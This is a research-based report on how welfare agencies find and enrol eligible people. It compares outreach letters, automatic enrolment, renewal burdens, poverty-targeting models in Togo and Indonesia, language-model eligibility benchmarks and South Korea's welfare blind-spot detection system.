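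People who enrolled because of either letter qualified for smaller benefits and had fewer hospital visits and chronic illnesses than those who enrolled without one. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The outreach therefore did least for the people who probably found the system hardest to use. Even in the group with access to help, 82% were not enrolled.

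A Belgian trial used the kind of data exchange that proactive matching depends on. Belgium's Increased Reimbursement scheme lowers what poorer households pay for health care. Under a 2014 decree, health insurers sent the tax authority a list of members not enrolled in the scheme, and the tax authority marked those whose taxable income was below the limit. The insurers then had to contact the marked members.

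The largest insurer planned to contact 183,024 household heads in six batches over 18 months. For *Improving Take-Up by Reaching Out to Potential Beneficiaries*, Van Gestel, Goedemé and colleagues (2023) had households randomly assigned to batches, so that the later batches could serve as a control group for the earlier ones without slowing the mailings. Eleven of the insurer's 19 regional departments took part, which gave a sample of 55,407 households.

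The letter and flyer raised take-up by 10 to 15 percentage points, to three or four times the rate in the control group. That is at least double the effect of the Pennsylvania letter, even though people had to make an appointment and bring documents. Trust may be part of the reason, since Belgians generally think these non-profit insurers are on their members' side. Some departments also phoned people, and about one household in six got an email first.

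Applications from people who didn't qualify also rose. Old data probably contributed, because the tax authority had used incomes from 2013 and the first letters went out in November 2015.

The Belgian households that responded had higher medical costs and used more medicines than those that didn't. The two studies made different comparisons, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the Pennsylvania result. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compared people who responded to a letter with people who enrolled without one. Van Gestel and colleagues compared those who responded with people who got a letter and did nothing. Both findings would hold if the neediest people tend to claim unprompted, the next neediest respond to a letter, and the least needy ignore it.

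Van Gestel and colleagues note that people short of money may use too little health care. Some of the households that ignored the letter could look healthy in an insurer's records because they couldn't afford to see a doctor.

### When letters have no effect

Linos and colleagues ran six randomised trials in California in 2018 and 2019, the smallest with about 38,000 households and the largest with more than a million. The state tax agency, county welfare offices and a non-profit group sent letters or texts about the federal EITC and California's version of it. The messages varied in who sent them, how formal they looked, whether they stated a sum of money and whether they pointed to free help with a tax return.

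None of the trials had a measurable effect on whether people filed a return or claimed the credit. One trial covered only people who had filed no return for three years. After getting a letter, about 9% of them filed and 2.4% claimed the credit, and no change to the letter's design moved the filing rate by more than 0.2 percentage points.

A single parent with two children and earnings of about $7,000 could get as much as $5,500 from the two credits together. Around 10% of people who got a text clicked on the link.

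Linos and colleagues think the task was too hard. To claim, people must file a tax return, which many low earners are not otherwise required to do. Earlier letters that worked had mostly gone to people who had already filed or used a programme like Medicaid.

The contact lists may also have weakened the results. Four of the trials used a marketing company's list of low-income households. The average age on the list was 60, some details were probably out of date, and many of the people may not have been due a credit. The other two trials used food aid records and included only households with an estimated credit of more than $50, so a lack of credits to claim doesn't explain their results. In one of these two, however, 43% of households had filed before the texts went out, which left fewer people who could respond.

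The California campaigns could easily have looked successful without a control group, because thousands of people who got a message went on to claim. mRelief's *Maryland SUN Bucks Impact Report* has the same problem. It describes a text campaign that invited families to check online whether they qualified for SNAP. In that campaign, 28,401 households, or 17%, began the check, and more than 2,700 newly enrolled after getting the messages, which implies an enrollment rate of about 1.6%. In Pennsylvania, 6% of people who were sent no letter enrolled within nine months, so the Maryland texts can't be credited with all 2,700 enrollments.

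A similar caution applies to MyFriendBen, a free and anonymous website where people enter their circumstances and see which benefits they might get. It started in Colorado in 2023 and has spread to North Carolina and four other states. *The MyFriendBen Benefits Screener* (Coffey and Chambers, 2026) evaluates the website's use in Colorado and North Carolina. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published the evaluation in August 2026.

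PeerTA's *How Digital Eligibility Screening Tools Can Improve Access to Public Benefits* (2026), a federal summary of the institute's work on the tool's early use, reports that many users discovered programmes they hadn't known about. Most of those who applied for something new got at least one benefit or service. Many still needed help to understand the requirements and finish an application. The high success rate among applicants suggests that the tool rarely leads people to apply without getting anything, but it doesn't measure how many would have applied anyway. People also have to find the website themselves, and those who do are probably more confident with forms and computers than those who don't.

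### Enrolling people unless they object

Even the best help leaves the last step to the claimant. A policy change in Massachusetts shows what happens when the state takes that step instead. From 2007 to 2013 the state ran an insurance programme for low-income people with no other cover. The poorest paid nothing, but they had to apply, prove that they were eligible and then choose among several free plans. Until 2010 the programme chose a plan for those who didn't respond. After the policy changed that year, they got no insurance.

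In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2022) compared the poorest group, whom the state had stopped enrolling automatically, with slightly better-off people who had always had to choose an insurance plan themselves. New enrolment in the poorest group immediately fell by 33% and stayed down. It jumped back up when the state briefly restored automatic enrolment in late 2010, then fell again. Fewer than 4% of enrollees also had other insurance, so few people can have failed to choose a plan because they were already covered.

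Everyone in this study had heard of the programme and completed an application, and only had to pick a free plan by phone, post or online. Earlier research suggests that a $470 rise in the annual price would also have led a third of people to drop out. Shepard and Wagner think that inattention and forgetfulness explain most of the effect. Failing to respond was more common among immigrants, people with signs of an unstable address and people moving over from Medicaid. An agency is also likely to have trouble reaching these people by letter.

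Whether this small burden excluded the neediest people depends on how one defines need. The people who didn't choose a plan were younger than those who did, 33% less likely to have a chronic illness and 44% cheaper to insure, so judged by health alone, they needed insurance less. But they were also poorer and lived in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Shepard and Wagner point out that excluding them saved the state little, because healthy people cost little to cover. They estimate that the extra step made the programme's targeting worse.

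Kleinman studied older people on Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a cash benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Almost everyone on SSI qualifies for SNAP, yet only about 40% of recipients aged 60 or over reported getting it. Between 1995 and 2010, 18 states introduced a combined application that let SSI recipients skip the usual SNAP interview. Kleinman compared these states with the others, and single people with married couples, whom many of the 18 states excluded. The policy raised SNAP take-up by 8 to 13 percentage points.

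Some states offered SNAP to people while they were applying for SSI, and some mailed a short form to people already receiving SSI. New York opened a SNAP case for each person on SSI and mailed them a payment card, which they activated by using it to buy food within 90 days. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania did much the same for existing SSI recipients. The mailed form raised SNAP take-up by about 7 percentage points, and the mailed card raised it by about 15, from roughly 45% to 60%. Because states chose their own designs, some of the gap between these two effects may reflect other differences between the states.

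The gains appeared to be about 20% larger among people with an above-average risk of going hungry, but the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, Kleinman's finding is the opposite of the Pennsylvania result, in a group that was already very poor.

Some people appeared to go without benefits even when a card was posted to them. Kleinman found that distance to shops was one obstacle. In areas where people were more likely to live far from a large food shop, automatic and joint enrolment had only 20% to 30% of the effect they had elsewhere. Under-reporting in the survey may also explain some of the shortfall. If 35% of these recipients failed to report SNAP, as in the survey as a whole, a state that enrolled everyone would appear to have a take-up rate of only 65%.

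### Losing people who were already enrolled

Making a process harder can cause people to lose benefits they already receive, as well as keep others from enrolling. In 2007 Indiana hired IBM to run its welfare offices, and IBM replaced local caseworkers with a website and call centres. The system automated the work around eligibility decisions but did not predict who was eligible. Claimants faced long waits, less tolerance for errors and no caseworker who knew their case. Indiana halted the rollout in 2009, after it had reached two-thirds of the state's counties, so the remaining counties provide a comparison.

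Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, linked the records of nearly three million recipients to tax data. A year after the change, enrolment was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been in SNAP, 24% lower in TANF, which gives cash to poor families with children, and 4% lower in Medicaid. The number of people joining fell by a similar proportion in all three programmes, but enrolment fell by different amounts, mainly because some benefits were harder to renew than others. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties four years after the state had scrapped the system.

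The people who dropped out at renewal had lower incomes, less education and more disabilities than those who stayed. Among new applicants, the system mostly deterred people who were better off. A study that averaged the two stages would have missed both effects. Wu and Meyer attribute the difference to who is present at each stage. Many people with modest needs consider applying, and some give up when it becomes difficult. The people who come up for renewal are much poorer on average and are more likely to include those who struggle most with the process.

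Some of the people who left may no longer have qualified, so the fall in enrolment does not show how many people were wrongly excluded. But if the system were mainly removing ineligible people, the poorest and most disabled recipients would be unlikely to leave first.

Unrath's California study follows 16 million SNAP recipients from 2005 to 2023. More than half of new recipients left the program within a year, when their first renewal was due, and most of those who left still had incomes low enough to qualify. But the reporting rules removed better-off households at higher rates. In a month when a report was due, a household whose income was too high was about three times as likely to leave as one that still qualified, with other characteristics held constant.

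These findings are compatible because most recipients are eligible. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 households still qualify, and that a renewal form removes 10% of the eligible households and 30% of the ineligible ones. It removes 90 eligible households and 30 ineligible ones. Ineligible households are three times as likely to be removed, but three-quarters of the removals are false exclusions.

In 2013 California began asking households for reports every six months instead of every three. The share of cases that lasted at least six months rose by more than 11%, and the gain was largest among households least likely to go hungry. Unrath still concludes that the change was worthwhile, because the three-month reports cost more to run than their better targeting was worth.

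In Indiana, therefore, needier people lost their benefits at renewal, while in California better-off people lost theirs at higher rates. The type of burden may explain the difference. A household due a small benefit may decide that a routine form isn't worth the trouble, but someone who is ill and can't get through to a call centre loses her benefit however much she needs it.

### How telling, helping and enrolling compare

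The table shows how many people each outreach or enrolment approach added for every 100 who didn't already have the benefit. The two figures from Kleinman are approximate because they are calculated from average take-up before the policy began.

| What people received | People gained per 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or text about a tax credit | no measurable gain | Linos and colleagues |
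| Letter about SNAP | 5 | Finkelstein and Notowidigdo |
| Letter about SNAP, with help by phone | 12 | Finkelstein and Notowidigdo |
| Letter from a health insurer | 10 to 15 | Van Gestel and colleagues |
| Short SNAP form, no interview | about 12 | Kleinman |
| SNAP card ready to use | about 27 | Kleinman |

These studies covered different people over different periods, so small differences between the rows mean little. The most reliable comparison is within the Pennsylvania trial, where adding help to a letter more than doubled its effect among otherwise similar people.

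Across the table, how much work recipients still have to do seems to matter more than how the message is worded. No letter made a difference when people had to file a tax return, and take-up rose the most when they only had to use a card in a shop. The effect of a reminder can also be brief. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite trials in which letters from the American tax authority increased EITC claims for one year but not the next, when people had to claim again.

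The approaches also reach different people. In Pennsylvania, letters and phone help mostly added people who were healthier and spoke English. Automatic enrolment in Massachusetts covered the people who didn't answer letters, who were poorer and moved more often. An agency that counted only how many people it added could choose letters because they are cheap and never notice whom they miss.

### People who are not on the list

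All of these studies drew their samples from existing records. Letters in the Pennsylvania trial went to people who already had Medicaid. The Belgian letters went to health insurer members whose recorded 2013 income was low enough, which left out anyone who had become poor since. Everyone in the Massachusetts study had applied for insurance, and everyone in Kleinman's main sample reported receiving SSI.

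Linos and colleagues tried to get beyond government records by buying a commercial list, but it had poorer information about income and families. Their trials with food aid recipients included only people who had a valid phone number and had agreed to get texts.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people on a list, but it provides no information about eligible people missing from that list. Suppose 200 households in a town qualify for a benefit that none of them gets, and the agency's records identify 120. If a letter persuades 10% of those 120 to enrol, 12 households gain the benefit. The measured gain would be 10 percentage points whether the records had missed 80 eligible households or only eight.

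The measured effect could even rise as the list left out more households that might qualify. If the agency dropped 40 households with doubtful addresses, and only one of them would have responded to the letter, 11 of the remaining 80 would respond. The measured effect would rise from 10% to about 14%, but one more eligible household would go without the benefit and the other 39 would never hear that they might qualify.

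## How accurate the models are when tested against known cases

To test a model's accuracy, researchers compare its decisions with answers established another way. For a poverty model, they usually survey a sample of households, work out which ones are poor and count how many of those the model would have selected. For a system that applies written rules, an expert can work out each answer by hand. Because the sample includes people the model would turn down, researchers can measure the exclusion rate. But the rate depends on how well the survey identifies who qualifies, and it doesn't account for people missing from the sample.

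### How Togo chose whom to pay

The best-known test of this kind comes from Novissi, an emergency cash programme that Togo launched in April 2020 as Covid lockdowns stopped people working. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had recorded nothing about wealth. It first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, identifying them by the occupations they had given when they registered to vote. Later that year it extended Novissi to the rural poor as a quota programme, with enough money for 29% of the people who registered in the chosen areas.

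Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they helped Togo's government choose who would receive aid. They first took an existing model's estimates, based on satellite images, of the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country. They averaged these estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, to rank the cantons by wealth, and the programme covered the poorest 100.

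The second step ranked individuals by how they used their phones. Togo's two mobile operators supplied records of calls, texts, mobile payments and the cell towers each phone had connected to, and the researchers turned these into more than 850 measures for each subscriber. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers who seemed to live in the eligible cantons and asked about their households and possessions, which produced 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used these interviews to train a machine learning model to predict each person's poverty from their phone records. Where people made their calls was especially informative.

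To test the model, the researchers repeatedly trained it on part of the sample and had it score the rest, so it never scored the people it had learned from. They then checked whether it picked out the poorest 29%. They also simulated a nationwide programme, using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019. The table gives the exclusion rates, calculated from the results Aiken and colleagues report.

| How people are chosen | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
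|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not tested | 40% |
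| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model missed fewer poor people than any other method Togo could have used. The rule from Lomé would have done worse than a lottery there, because the poorest rural people were not especially likely to work in the informal occupations it listed. Nationally, the phone model's advantage mostly disappeared. The model was two points better than paying everyone in the poorest cantons, which is within the margin of error, and slightly worse than paying farm workers.

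The last three methods would have needed an up-to-date register of households, which Togo didn't have. With a register, a national programme using these methods would have missed between 37% and 46% of the poor. The evidence that a register would also have helped in the rural programme is much weaker. The only such method tested there, an asset index, did no better than a lottery. However, the index used just ten items and mostly reflected whether people had a toilet, a radio or a motorcycle.

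### What the 53% measures

The rural test produced one error rate instead of two because the number of people selected equalled the number of poor people. Suppose 290 of 1,000 people are poor and the programme pays 290 people. If it pays only 136 of the poor, it misses the other 154 and pays 154 people who are not poor instead. The exclusion and inclusion error rates are therefore both 154/290, or 53%. Changing the threshold can't reduce one error at the expense of the other without also changing the budget.

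Overall accuracy is again a poor measure of performance. The phone model classified 69% of people correctly, but a lottery would have classified 59% correctly.

The budget, rather than a poverty line, set the 29% cutoff. By the survey's estimates, about 76% of people in the rural sample lived on less than $1.90 a day, then the international poverty line. Even with a perfect ranking, a programme that pays 29% of people would exclude 62% of that group. The 53% therefore measures how well the model ranked people, and the share of people in poverty who received no payment was much larger.

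The "true" ranking was also an estimate. Measuring a family's consumption took an in-person interview of about three hours, covering more than 200 items, which the researchers couldn't do by phone. They instead used a proxy means test based on 12 household traits, with weights drawn from the earlier national survey. The test explained about 48% of the variation in consumption across the country. A version fitted only to rural households explained 17% of the variation among them.

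The evaluation in rural Novissi compared one estimate with another, because the phone model was trained on the same proxy means test that was used to check its accuracy. The proxy means test could rank a trader who owns a motorcycle as fairly well off even if she lost all her income in the lockdown. The phone model could learn to do the same, and her exclusion would then be counted as correct. In the national simulation, where the researchers had both measures, every method looked more accurate when checked against the proxy means test than against consumption. The real exclusion rate in rural Novissi was therefore probably above 53%. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because the choice of measure made little difference to how the phone model compared with the others.

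### How quickly a model goes out of date

Togo finished its phone survey in October 2020 and began the rural payments in November, so the model was about as current as it could be. Aiken and colleagues also tested a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old. The share of poor people correctly identified fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the gain from using phone data instead of geography. People's phone use had changed, and so had some of their incomes, especially after the pandemic began.

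Even that figure leaves out the people whom ageing data harmed most, because it measures the decline only among people whose phone numbers appeared in both 2019 and 2020. Of the numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network in 2019, so a system running on the old records could not have scored their owners at all.

Proxy means tests also become less accurate over time. Aiken and colleagues support this point with a 2018 study of such targeting in Africa, *A poor means test?*, by Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle. They calibrated their own test on the same survey they used to test it, and they warn that 37% is probably the best such a test could achieve.

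### Proxy means tests and the Indonesian study

Most proxy means tests use regression, which makes it hard to identify the very poorest households. A regression predicts the average consumption of households with the same traits, so a family much poorer than others with a similar roof and the same number of children will get a score that is too high. Brown and colleagues' study is also usually cited for the concern that such regressions exclude many poor households.

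Togo's test explained 48% of the variation in consumption, within the range of 41% to 66% for national proxy means tests in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica. The tests do worst where nearly everyone is poor, because there are smaller differences between households for the traits to reflect. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) cites a comparison of nine programmes in the Sahel in which proxy means tests found poor households better than local communities did, but neither method worked well in uniformly poor places.

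Gonzales Martinez and Cooray tried to make the models more accurate in Indonesia by accounting for geography. They used about 1.5 million survey records from 2016 to 2020 and counted the poorest 40% of households as poor. Their method groups neighbouring districts into clusters and fits a separate model to each, so that the same possessions can indicate different levels of wealth in different regions. They report that this cut the exclusion rate from 28% to 20%.

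However, the two figures come from different kinds of model. The 28% comes from an ordinary linear regression. Its inclusion rate was also 28%, and as in Togo, equal rates imply that the model selected as many households as were poor. The 20% comes from a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that labels each household poor or not poor. Its inclusion rate was about 44%. The table shows roughly what these rates imply for 100 households, 40 of them poor.

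| | Selected | Poor and selected | Not poor but selected | Poor and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear regression** | 40 | 29 | 11 | 11 |
| **Naive Bayes with geography** | 57 | 32 | 25 | 8 |

The classifier selects 17 more households than the regression and finds three more poor ones. The regression leaves out 60 households, 11 of them poor, so choosing 17 of those 60 at random would also find about three poor households. Selecting more households can therefore explain most or all of the fall from 28% to 20% in the share of poor households missed. Someone who thinks missing a poor household is five times as bad as paying a better-off one might still prefer the larger programme, but would have no reason to prefer the classifier to adding 17 households to the regression's list at random.

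Adding geographic data lowered the classifier's exclusion rate, which had been 29% without it, and left its inclusion rate unchanged. It did not lower the regression's exclusion rate, and it raised the regression's inclusion rate from 28% to 32%. In a second dataset that ran to 2021, the lowest exclusion rate fell only from 27% to 24%, again with a classifier that selected many households that were not poor. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray attribute the smaller gain to missing data for 2021, which they had filled in with averages from earlier years.

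The Togolese and Indonesian researchers published enough for outsiders to find these weaknesses. Nothing comparable appears to be public for Family Score, a system from the Indian engineering institute IIT Kanpur that was shown in Andhra Pradesh in 2026. Without an exclusion rate or a comparison with a survey, outsiders can't tell whether it would choose recipients more accurately than a lottery. The neighbouring state of Telangana has already used data matching in welfare decisions without publishing the code or verifiable performance data, according to an investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

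### Language models that apply eligibility rules

Poverty models estimate something that nobody has recorded. When a language model applies eligibility rules, the rules are written down and the claimant knows most of the facts, so the task is to get those facts through the right questions and reason correctly from the answers.

Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, tested how accurately language models determine eligibility for 82 benefits and services in New York City. They invented households of up to six people and had one language model play a member of each household. The model under test read the rules, questioned this simulated person and decided which benefits and services the household qualified for. The researchers had written a small program for each benefit to determine the correct answer.

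The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when the exclusion and inclusion rates are both low. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 35.7 when it reasoned in words before each step, slightly below the 36.3 for random guessing. They also had GPT-4o turn each benefit's rules into a computer program before the conversation began. The program determined which facts were still missing, the model asked for them, and the program made the decision. This raised the average to 55.6. One of the researchers, doing the same task on a smaller set of cases, got about 90% of the decisions right.

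The averages don't show that the direction of the errors differed between two sets of test households. One set, of 25 households, was meant to resemble the city's population. The other, of 56, covered as many ways of qualifying or failing to qualify as possible, so it contained more unusual cases.

| GPT-4o's method | Households | Exclusion rate | Inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning in words** | Typical | 75% | 82% |
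| **Writing a program** | Typical | 33% | 44% |
| **Reasoning in words** | Varied | 54% | 44% |
| **Writing a program** | Varied | 61% | 29% |

Among typical households, writing a program greatly reduced both false inclusions and missed eligible people. Among the varied households, it reduced false inclusions but missed more eligible people, and the F1 score didn't change. An agency that looked only at the average would see a large improvement and might not notice that people in unusual circumstances had become more likely to be wrongly denied. These results are rough because GPT-4o went through each test only once and the typical set contained fewer than 40 cases in which a household qualified.

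Some of the mistakes would repeatedly affect the same kinds of family. When the models reasoned in words, their questions often covered only the person answering, although a child or grandparent might be the one who qualified. Both methods missed less common arrangements, such as children who live with their parents but are not their tax dependants. The program-writing method also could not continue if someone answered "I don't know". Toles and colleagues advise against letting such a system make the final decision.

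*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a more cautious design, an assistant for organisations that provide mental health support. GPT-4 picks out facts such as age, income and savings, but formulas written by people, rather than the model, determine which benefits a person probably qualifies for. Staff can check and update these formulas, but someone has to update them whenever the rules change.

Newer models are better, but they still make many mistakes. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers 459 situations that people face when they apply for SNAP or try to keep it. As in the New York test, a language model plays the claimant, and experts listed about seven things a good answer to each question should contain. In October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of these criteria on the 230 questions used for scoring. The best score in June was 71.7%, but Vals AI has since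 revised the test, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

Asking the claimant questions improved the models' scores far more than searching the web. Across the models that Vals AI studied in detail, the average score was 28% when they had to answer at once, 33% with web search, 53% when they could ask the claimant questions and 58% when they could do both. The models did worst where the answer depended on a local office's procedures, where the law had recently changed, as it had for immigrants, or where several rules interacted. They again did poorly on household composition, scoring 55%.

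The score of 76.9% reflects how well the answers met the marking criteria, so it doesn't mean that 23% of people would get a wrong decision. An answer can lose marks for leaving out a deadline but correctly say that someone qualifies, or meet most of the criteria but wrongly say that they don't. The score doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it gives no rate of wrongful exclusion. Another language model marks the answers, and its marks differed from the experts' on about a fifth of the criteria that both assessed.

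Guarino's smaller test, in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, shows the direction of error more clearly. He asked roughly 45 models the same question about SNAP's asset limits. Many websites mention such a limit, but 37 states and Washington, DC, don't apply one to most applicants. A model that repeats those websites could therefore discourage eligible people with some savings from applying. Newer models gave markedly better answers than older ones.

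Tax credits involve calculations as well as eligibility rules. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the leading models of mid-2025 computed fewer than a third of American tax returns correctly, and wrong decisions about eligibility were among the recurring errors. Language models could also treat people differently on the same facts, and tests can reveal whether this leads to systematic exclusion. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes questions on 50 American benefits in which the user supplies everything needed for a decision, so an answer that changes with the way the user talks is an error.

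Agencies may get more from these models by giving them to staff rather than to claimants. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A caseworker may also notice a wrong answer that a claimant would accept.

### People who are missing from the test

Rural Novissi paid people through their phones, and the researchers tested it on a sample drawn from phone records. People without phones could therefore be missing from the programme, the training data and the test. In the earlier in-person survey, 71% of rural men and 33% of rural women owned a phone. Households that gave interviewers no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

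The researchers found that the phone model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and they found no significant exclusion of particular ethnic groups. But they could check this only for households with a phone number that matched the operators' records. A model can treat men and women equally within that group while the programme excludes most rural women because they don't own a phone.

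Nonresponse creates a similar gap. Only 35% of the phone numbers drawn for the 2020 survey led to a completed interview. The researchers gave more weight to respondents whose phone use resembled that of people who didn't respond, but weighting can't correct for differences that don't appear in phone records.

The test of the model also leaves out the other steps required before someone was paid. People needed a voter card, had to know about Novissi, and had to register by phone, which took an average of four attempts. About 35% to 40% of eligible voters tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. The model identified 61% of the poor people in the 2020 survey who had completed these steps, compared with 47% of poor people in the whole sample. Multiplying the rates for trying, succeeding and then being identified suggests that only about 15% to 18% of the poorest voters in the eligible cantons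 would have been paid. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sources, but it implies that more poor people missed out before the model scored them than because of its mistakes.

Tests of language models leave out even more, because a simulated claimant has already found the chatbot, knows her own circumstances and keeps answering until the model has finished. Toles and colleagues checked 61 of their simulated answers and found that 60 matched the household's profile. Real people forget what they earned, misunderstand questions and give up, and Joan would not start the conversation because she has never heard of the benefit.

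## What the operating records of proactive systems show

An accuracy test usually covers one sample at one time. An agency that runs a proactive system also builds up records of everyone it selects and what happened to them afterwards. South Korea has such figures going back to 2015 for a system that searches for households in crisis.

### How South Korea looks for households in crisis

In February 2014, a mother and her two daughters took their own lives in Songpa, a district of Seoul. They left 700,000 won for their last rent and bills, with a note of apology, according to Asia Economy's *What the Three Mothers in Suwon Left Behind*. *Application-Requirementism* (Hyon Joo Lee, 2026) lists illness, debt, lost income and strict benefit rules among the causes. The deaths led to a new law on finding people who need benefits, and in December 2015 the government started its "welfare blind-spot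 detection system".

*국내 사회보장 영역에서 인공지능 기술 적용 현황과 함의* (Kim Eun-ha, 2025) describes the system run by the Korea Social Security Information Service, a public body where Kim heads a research centre. The system collects 47 kinds of data, including power and water cut-offs and unpaid health insurance premiums. Each round starts with about 11 million records. Before the model scores anyone, the system merges duplicates and removes people who have died or have no known address, which leaves about 9.5 million people.

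A machine learning model then picks out about 150,000 people at high risk, or 1.6% of those screened, and the ministry sends their names to local governments. The round that began in October 2026 included about 190,000 people, according to Shin Do-kyung's *복지부, 19만명 대상 복지사각지대 발굴* (2026).

The first model used 16 kinds of data and a mix of standard statistical methods. Since 2017 the system has relied mainly on XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. In 2019 the operators split the model into one version for people who live alone and one for larger households. The 2024 version used 45 kinds of data and combined the predictions of several models by vote.

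The model flags people for officials to contact but doesn't award benefits. An official from the neighbourhood welfare team phones or visits each person on the list, helps them apply if they might qualify for public support, and enters the outcome in the system, where it helps to refine the model. A mistaken flag mostly wastes an official's time, so under the basic rule the threshold could be low. In practice, the number of officials limits how many names are worth sending.

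### Who got help

The table uses Kim Eun-ha's yearly figures, with the last two columns calculated from them. Basic livelihood benefits are South Korea's main income support for the poor.

| Year | People flagged | People supported | Support rate | Got basic livelihood benefits | Public support, as % of people flagged | Private help, as % of people supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 114,609 | 18,318 | 16.0% | 1,966 | 12.2% | 24% |
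| 2016 | 208,653 | 46,780 | 22.4% | 3,064 | 14.7% | 35% |
| 2017 | 298,638 | 76,638 | 25.7% | 6,712 | 16.0% | 38% |
| 2018 | 366,755 | 133,490 | 36.4% | 18,345 | 17.8% | 51% |
| 2019 | 633,075 | 228,009 | 36.0% | 17,674 | 10.6% | 71% |
| 2020 | 1,098,134 | 442,652 | 40.3% | 23,723 | 11.7% | 71% |
| 2021 | 1,339,909 | 663,874 | 49.5% | 28,611 | 12.3% | 75% |
| 2022 | 1,208,086 | 606,101 | 50.2% | 25,708 | 13.2% | 74% |
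| 2023 | 1,388,689 | 686,439 | 49.4% | 22,963 | 9.5% | 81% |

The share of flagged people who received support tripled between 2015 and 2023, but private help from food banks, the Red Cross, the Community Chest and individual donors accounts for all of the increase. The share who got private help rose from 4% to 40%, while the share who got public support fell. In 2023, 22,963 people, fewer than 2% of those flagged, got basic livelihood benefits.

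A food parcel doesn't show that the system found someone who was missing a benefit they were entitled to, although it may matter a great deal to a hungry family.

Hyon Joo Lee cites an analysis in which only 4.3% of the people the system identified between 2016 and 2021 were approved for basic livelihood benefits. (Kim Eun-ha's figures for those years give about 2.5%, perhaps because they count people again each time the system flags them.) Lee favours the explanation that the model finds people in real trouble whom the benefit rules turn away, rather than that it picks the wrong people. She also cites a survey of people below the poverty line who weren't getting the benefits. The most common reason for not applying, given by 19.3%, was that they expected to be refused because the criteria were so strict. Only 1.9% didn't know about the programme, and 1.3% found the process too complicated.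 If Lee is right, a better model would mostly find more people whom officials can't help.

In 2025 the system flagged 1.37 million people and 63.9% got support, the highest rate so far, according to Park's *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (2026). Private help went to 579,000 people and public support to 298,000, or about 22% of those flagged, more than double the 2023 share. If the ministry counted in the same way in both years, this is the first large rise in public support since 2018. But public support includes items such as reduced utility charges, so it could have grown without many more people getting a regular income. Emergency aid has remained rare, reaching 1.4% of the 9.45 million people flagged since 2015, according to Seoul Shinmun's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026).

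Others now also judge the system by its support rate. In October 2026 its operator won a public-sector AI award, and Edaily's *AI로 복지서비스 지원율 3배 높였다…한국사회보장정보원 공공혁신 수상* (2026) cites a rise of 43.8 percentage points in the rate over ten years. An operator could raise the rate further by no longer flagging people whom officials struggle to find.

### The people who were not on the list

The support rate is calculated only from the people flagged, so it provides no information about anyone else. South Korea has learned about the people its system missed mainly when some of them died.

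In 2020 a 60-year-old woman died in poverty in Bangbae-dong, a neighbourhood of Seoul, and her body was not found for more than half a year. Her son, who had a developmental disability, became homeless after the electricity and gas went off, and a social worker who met him reported the death. Yoo reports in *Six Years After the Songpa Three Mothers Incident* that the family had 100 months of unpaid health insurance premiums. The alert system did not flag them because the woman received a housing benefit of about 250,000 won a month, and the system excluded everyone on any of the basic livelihood benefits on the assumption that local officials already knew them.

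One line in the system's rules left existing recipients out of its alerts, so by design it missed everyone who had a small benefit and needed more. One such recipient had refused to apply for larger benefits because officials would have contacted her former husband and her daughter, whose incomes counted under the rules. After her death, the ministry considered sending alerts about existing recipients too, but an official warned that this would add to local governments' workload. In a typical month, about 4.5 million people were behind with their premiums, and the system notified local governments of about 200,000.

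Two years later, a woman in her sixties and her two daughters died in Suwon, south of Seoul. The mother had cancer, and the daughters had rare incurable diseases. The system had recorded one warning sign for them, unpaid health insurance, but didn't put them on its list, Asia Economy reports. They lived in Suwon but had kept their registration in another city, Hwaseong, apparently to avoid debt collectors, according to its *Neglected Vulnerable Groups*.

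*Reexamine the welfare information system*, a newspaper editorial from August 2022, reports that a social worker went to the Hwaseong address because of the unpaid premiums, found that the family had left, and took the matter no further. A lower threshold would have sent an official to the same empty home. The editorial adds that the family would have qualified for 1.2 million won a month in emergency aid and help with medical and housing costs.

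Kim Young-won's *No More "Se Monyeo Incident"* describes the changes the government announced that November. The government added data on serious illness and arranged to get phone numbers from telecoms companies so that officials could trace people who had moved. It also planned to assess whole households. The old model scored people individually, so a father with cancer and a son with unpaid loans would each get a modest score even though their household was plainly in trouble.

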